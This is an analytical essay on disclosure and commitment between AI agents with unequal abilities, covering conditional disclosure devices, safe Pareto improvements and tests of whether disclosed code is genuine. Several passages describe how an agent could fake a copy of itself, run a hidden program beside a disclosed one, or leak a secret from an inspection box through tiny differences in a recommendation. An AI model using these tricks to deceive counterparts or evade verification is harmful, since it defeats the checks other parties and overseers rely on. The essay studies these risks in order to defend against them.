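Suppose five agents each sell one item, worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20, and each can prove what its item is worth. If all five stay silent, a buyer will pay the average, $60, so the agents with the two best items disclose. The remaining three items are worth $40 on average, so the agent with the $60 item discloses too, and then the agent with the $40 item does for the same reason. The last agent can stay silent, but the buyer will still know that its item is worth $20.

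This depends on the buyer knowing that every seller could have disclosed. Suppose half the sellers of each item have no way of proving its value. The other sellers of the $40 and $20 items can then stay silent too, because the buyer can't tell the two groups apart, and every silent seller gets about $51. A weaker agent may likewise be unable to prove much about its own code, which would give it an excuse for silence. The excuse is less convincing if the stronger agent offers to do the analysis itself.

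Disclosure can also harm an agent that has nothing shameful to hide. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party that learned everything about the other would offer it terms barely better than no deal. In some equilibria of these cases, the party with private information is worse off than it would be if it could not disclose.

### A private fact that is also a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which unravelling fails. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of disputed territory, and the two go to war if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know how well armed Country 2 is.

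In this illustration, the territory is worth 1, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins 70 per cent of the time if it is well armed and 30 per cent if badly armed. Country 1 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Country 2 is well armed.

A well-armed Country 2 expects 0.6 from a war, so it accepts nothing less. A badly armed one accepts 0.2. If Country 1 offers 0.6, it always keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is badly armed and gets 0.2 from a war when Country 2 is well armed, for an average of 0.44. Since 0.44 is more than 0.4, Country 1 makes the low offer, and a well-armed Country 2 fights.

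Country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors count its weapons. But it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would see which. If Country 1 made a sneak attack on the weak point, it would gain 0.1 and Country 2 would lose 0.15. Country 1 would lose 0.2 by attacking the other place, so it won't attack without knowing which place is weak.

| If Country 2 is well armed | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
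|---|---|---|
| It refuses inspection, and they fight | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| It admits inspectors, and Country 1 attacks the weak point | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| It admits inspectors on agreed terms | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A well-armed Country 2 does better to fight than to admit the inspectors freely, so a refusal doesn't show that Country 2 is badly armed. If a well-armed Country 2 had no weak point, it would admit them, and Country 1 could then treat a refusal as a sign that Country 2 is badly armed.

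### Disclosure on a condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme makes the outcome in the last row of the table possible. Each player submits a commitment device, which can be a program. The device reads the other player's device, then determines whether its owner discloses private facts and how its owner acts. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device commits to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. Otherwise, Country 2 discloses nothing and fights.

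Under these terms, Country 1 gives a badly armed Country 2 slightly more than it had to (0.3 instead of 0.2), but its own average still rises from 0.44 to 0.46.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any reachable outcome in which each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as they could. The theorem assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure or break a commitment, and that the players share a source of randomness. The punishment may also depend on keeping secrets from the player who broke the terms.

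The devices in the proof recognise only exact matches, which makes them as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that runs its opponent to see whether it would disclose and keep to the agreed action. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, theirs occasionally cooperates without checking to avoid an endless loop, and when it does, it also discloses.

A cheat can exploit unchecked disclosures. If they make up 1 per cent of cases, the theorem limits the gain from cheating to about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game. If they make up 10 per cent, the limit is 23 per cent. But the simulations run deeper when unchecked disclosures are rarer, and the number of program calls grows exponentially with depth. A weaker agent that can't run deep simulations has to make unchecked disclosures more often, which leaves it more open to cheating.

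### Equal text, unequal information

The scheme treats an agent's private facts as separate from the device, so the agent can disclose or withhold them. In ordinary code, the facts and the device may be in the same file. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that once an agent shares its source code, the other agent may be able to read the first agent's private information without disclosing any of its own.

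When two agents differ in ability, only one of them is likely to learn from an exchange of code. If they swap complete files at the same moment, the stronger agent finds the weaker one's price limit and flaws, while the weaker agent sees only numbers it can't interpret. Both have met the condition "I'll show you mine if you show me yours", but only the stronger agent has learned anything. The weaker agent has also lost its means of punishment if that depended on a secret. Once Country 1 knows the weak point and hasn't bound itself, Country 2 gets 0.45 whether it accepts an offer of 0.6 or fights.

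The condition has to be a promise that the weaker agent can check, though the agent may be able to tolerate some doubt. If Country 1's promise is false with probability *f*, disclosing gives Country 2 an average payoff of 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.45*f*, which is better than fighting as long as *f* is below 40 per cent. If an attack on the weak point would reduce Country 2's payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.15, *f* has to be below about 14 per cent. An agent can only calculate these limits if it knows its own flaws.

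DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two remedies. One is modular code, which would let an agent show the part that makes decisions without showing the part that stores its secrets. The other is a secure box in which copies of both agents inspect each other. The copies report back only what the devices have agreed to disclose, and if one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

The box would have to be very good at spotting hidden messages. Country 2's secret is only which of two places is weak, so Country 1's copy could reveal it by recommending an offer of 0.700 for one place and 0.701 for the other. A weaker agent should therefore insist that the copies choose from a very short list, such as "deal on the agreed terms" and "no deal". A copy could still signal the location by rejecting the deal, but its owner would lose the deal. The weaker agent also needs some reason to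 trust whoever built the box.

### A floor under failed bargains

Two agents that read each other's code perfectly may still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a Scheduling Game in which two AI assistants each name a time slot, and their owners meet only if the slots match.

| | Second names slot 1 | Second names slot 2 | Second names slot 3 |
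|---|---|---|---|
| First names slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First names slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First names slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant expects the other to give in, each may submit a program that always names its own owner's favourite slot, and both owners get nothing.

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Meeting in slot 1 or slot 2 is efficient, and the worse of these gives each player 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how each player can be sure of at least this much, which is what it would get by conceding completely. Their programs work in three steps:

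1. Each program checks whether the other is of the same kind. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, each lists the better outcomes it would accept, and its list can depend on how the other program makes its own. If the lists overlap, they play an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they keep to the defaults.

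Each player adds outcomes to its list that give the other player no more than the floor, or no more than it would have got anyway. The other player then has no reason to bargain harder to get them. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to lose by extending its list this way. If both players do so, both get at least the floor. For example, the two stubborn assistants could meet in slot 3 and get 1 each.

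The proof assumes that both players know all the payoffs, and that neither expects the other to punish it for the longer list. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, wrote in a 2026 research agenda that the published program needs reworking. The program offers its fallback to any program of the same kind, however aggressively that program bargains, so the other side has little to lose by asking for more. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the group hasn't yet confirmed that it works.

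A safety net can also make both sides more stubborn before any program runs. Without one, the first assistant should insist on slot 1 only if it thinks the second will give in more than a quarter of the time. If every mismatch leads to slot 3, insisting is better however small that chance is. Two assistants that reason this way always end up with 1 each, although agreeing on slot 1 or slot 2 would have given them a total of 4.

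The floor helps a weaker agent only when a failed bargain would be worse for it than giving in. When two players divide $10, giving one of them everything is efficient, so the floor guarantees the other nothing. The floor would matter much more in the agenda's example, where two AIs negotiate over a successor's values and one will trigger a doomsday device if the other refuses its demand.

The weaker agent must also be able to check three things about the stronger one's program: whether its text matches an agreed template, what its default strategy would do, and how it would have responded to other programs. The first is easy, and the second is hard if the strategy is a large neural network. The third is harder still, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says the result requires agents to verify it precisely. A weaker agent could manage all three if both sides used a short template with a fixed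 demand and a written list of fallbacks, but it still couldn't tell whether the stronger agent had raised its demand because it knew about the fallback.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All these terms are useless if the stronger agent shows one program and runs another. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AGIs, AIs with broad abilities at or above the human level, could give each other copies of themselves to inspect. The post belongs to a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

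A reader asked under the post how an agent would know that it had received a true copy. One of the authors agreed that the question was important and knew of no paper on open-source games that really discussed it. They had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee. But AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the author didn't know which ability would grow faster.

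That leaves the question open for two equally capable agents. If one agent is stronger, it is probably better at both faking a copy and spotting a fake.

*How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a forum discussion, proposes several checks. A recipient could run the disclosed copy in a sandbox and compare its behaviour with the real agent's over time. This would catch a crude fake, but not one that differs from the real agent only when the deal is at stake. The recipient could also audit detailed logs of the other agent's computation. Good logs could show that the disclosed program ran, but could not rule out another program running beside it.

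One contributor suggests using up the other agent's spare computing power so that it can't run a secret program. If its hardware can do 100 units of work an hour and the disclosed program needs 60, the inspector could demand that it spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Another contributor objects that the agent might have a faster algorithm or better hardware than the inspector expects. If the hardware can do 120 units an hour, for example, the agent still has 20 to spare. A weaker inspector is especially likely to underestimate a stronger agent in this way.

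A stronger agent can estimate what a weaker agent is able to run more accurately than the weaker agent can estimate the same about the stronger one. The weaker agent may therefore find it easier to prove that its code is genuine, which helps it in games where it gains from committing itself.

The contributors also discuss having both agents build a joint successor in a neutral place where each can watch. As with Dai's merger, the weaker agent would have to understand the successor's design. A sceptic adds that either agent could secretly build a second successor.

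Controlling the goods is enough for many deals. If the short program that releases the payment runs on a third party's server, the weaker agent needs to trust only that server and that program, whatever else the stronger agent runs, because no other program can move the money. This wouldn't have protected Country 2, since Country 1 could attack the weak point without going through any server.

### Showing less

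An agent can avoid some of these problems by disclosing less. In a longer version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton show that Country 2 wouldn't need a conditional device if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Similarly, a certificate could prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the rest of the program. They warn that this may be impossible for a neural network whose parts aren't cleanly separated.

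Disclosing a single property can still reveal others. In another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a village has warriors camped on a mountain, with tougher warriors higher up. An attacker wants to land near the warriors, while the village wants it to land as high up as possible, far from the houses. If the village proves how tough its warriors are, it also reveals roughly how high they are camped. With the costs that DiGiovanni and Clifton choose, about 62 per cent of possible villages therefore stay silent and end up fighting, although some of them could have reached a settlement better for both sides.

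The reader may also wonder why the agent chose that property. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many more tests the sender could run, and the sender could gain from picking among the results, the sender does worse than if it could bind itself to the one test. A stronger agent's capacity for extra tests is probably harder to judge, so a weaker reader should be the one to choose the property and the test.

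Disclosing in stages limits what an agent loses before it finds out that the other side isn't cooperating. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* applies a similar idea to commitments, which become binding only after a compulsory delay. At the end of the delay, each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the others have done.

Unlike a commitment, a disclosure can't be withdrawn. If the weaker agent discloses its program in stages, one stage may also reveal much more than another of the same size. For example, revealing two letters of Bob's four-letter password would cut the possibilities from 456,976 to 676. A stronger reader may be able to work out the rest of a program from the first few parts, so the weaker agent should begin with parts that would do no harm alone or together.

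### An agent for one deal

The weaker agent can also keep its code private and write a short program that handles only this deal. Language models can already write such programs, as they did for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study a related arrangement, in which players tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the players do.

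If a buyer's full agent discloses that it would pay up to $1,000, a strong seller charges $1,000 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer could instead send a program that offers $700 once and then stops. If the seller's own lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $1,000, the seller accepts half the time and the buyer gains $150 on average. The seller's average gain falls from $300 to $75.

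The buyer and seller together gain $225 instead of $300, because the program misses every deal that needs a price above $700. The seller also has to believe that no better offer will follow. The buyer can make this easier to believe by giving the program only $700 and no way to ask for more, but it would still have to convince the seller that it won't send a second program later.

The stronger agent can see the program's rule, including any mistakes in it. But a mistake in a ten-line program is easier to find beforehand than one in a neural network, and it puts at risk only what the program controls. The stronger agent could also write a simple program, which would let the weaker agent check the stronger one's side of the deal.

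| Terms | What they protect | What remains at risk | What the stronger agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | All of the weaker agent's code | The other side may assume the worst or leave | Its whole gain, if it won't deal without disclosure |
| Disclose one property | Secrets and flaws unrelated to that property | Anything the reader can infer from it | The chance to look for flaws, and some assurance about other behaviour |
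| Disclose in stages | Whatever the agent hasn't yet shown | Everything it has shown, permanently | Time, and the chance to take everything at once |
| Write a simple agent for this deal | The main agent's code, limits and flaws | The money or goods the simple agent controls | Profit from knowing the other's limit, and deals that need flexibility |
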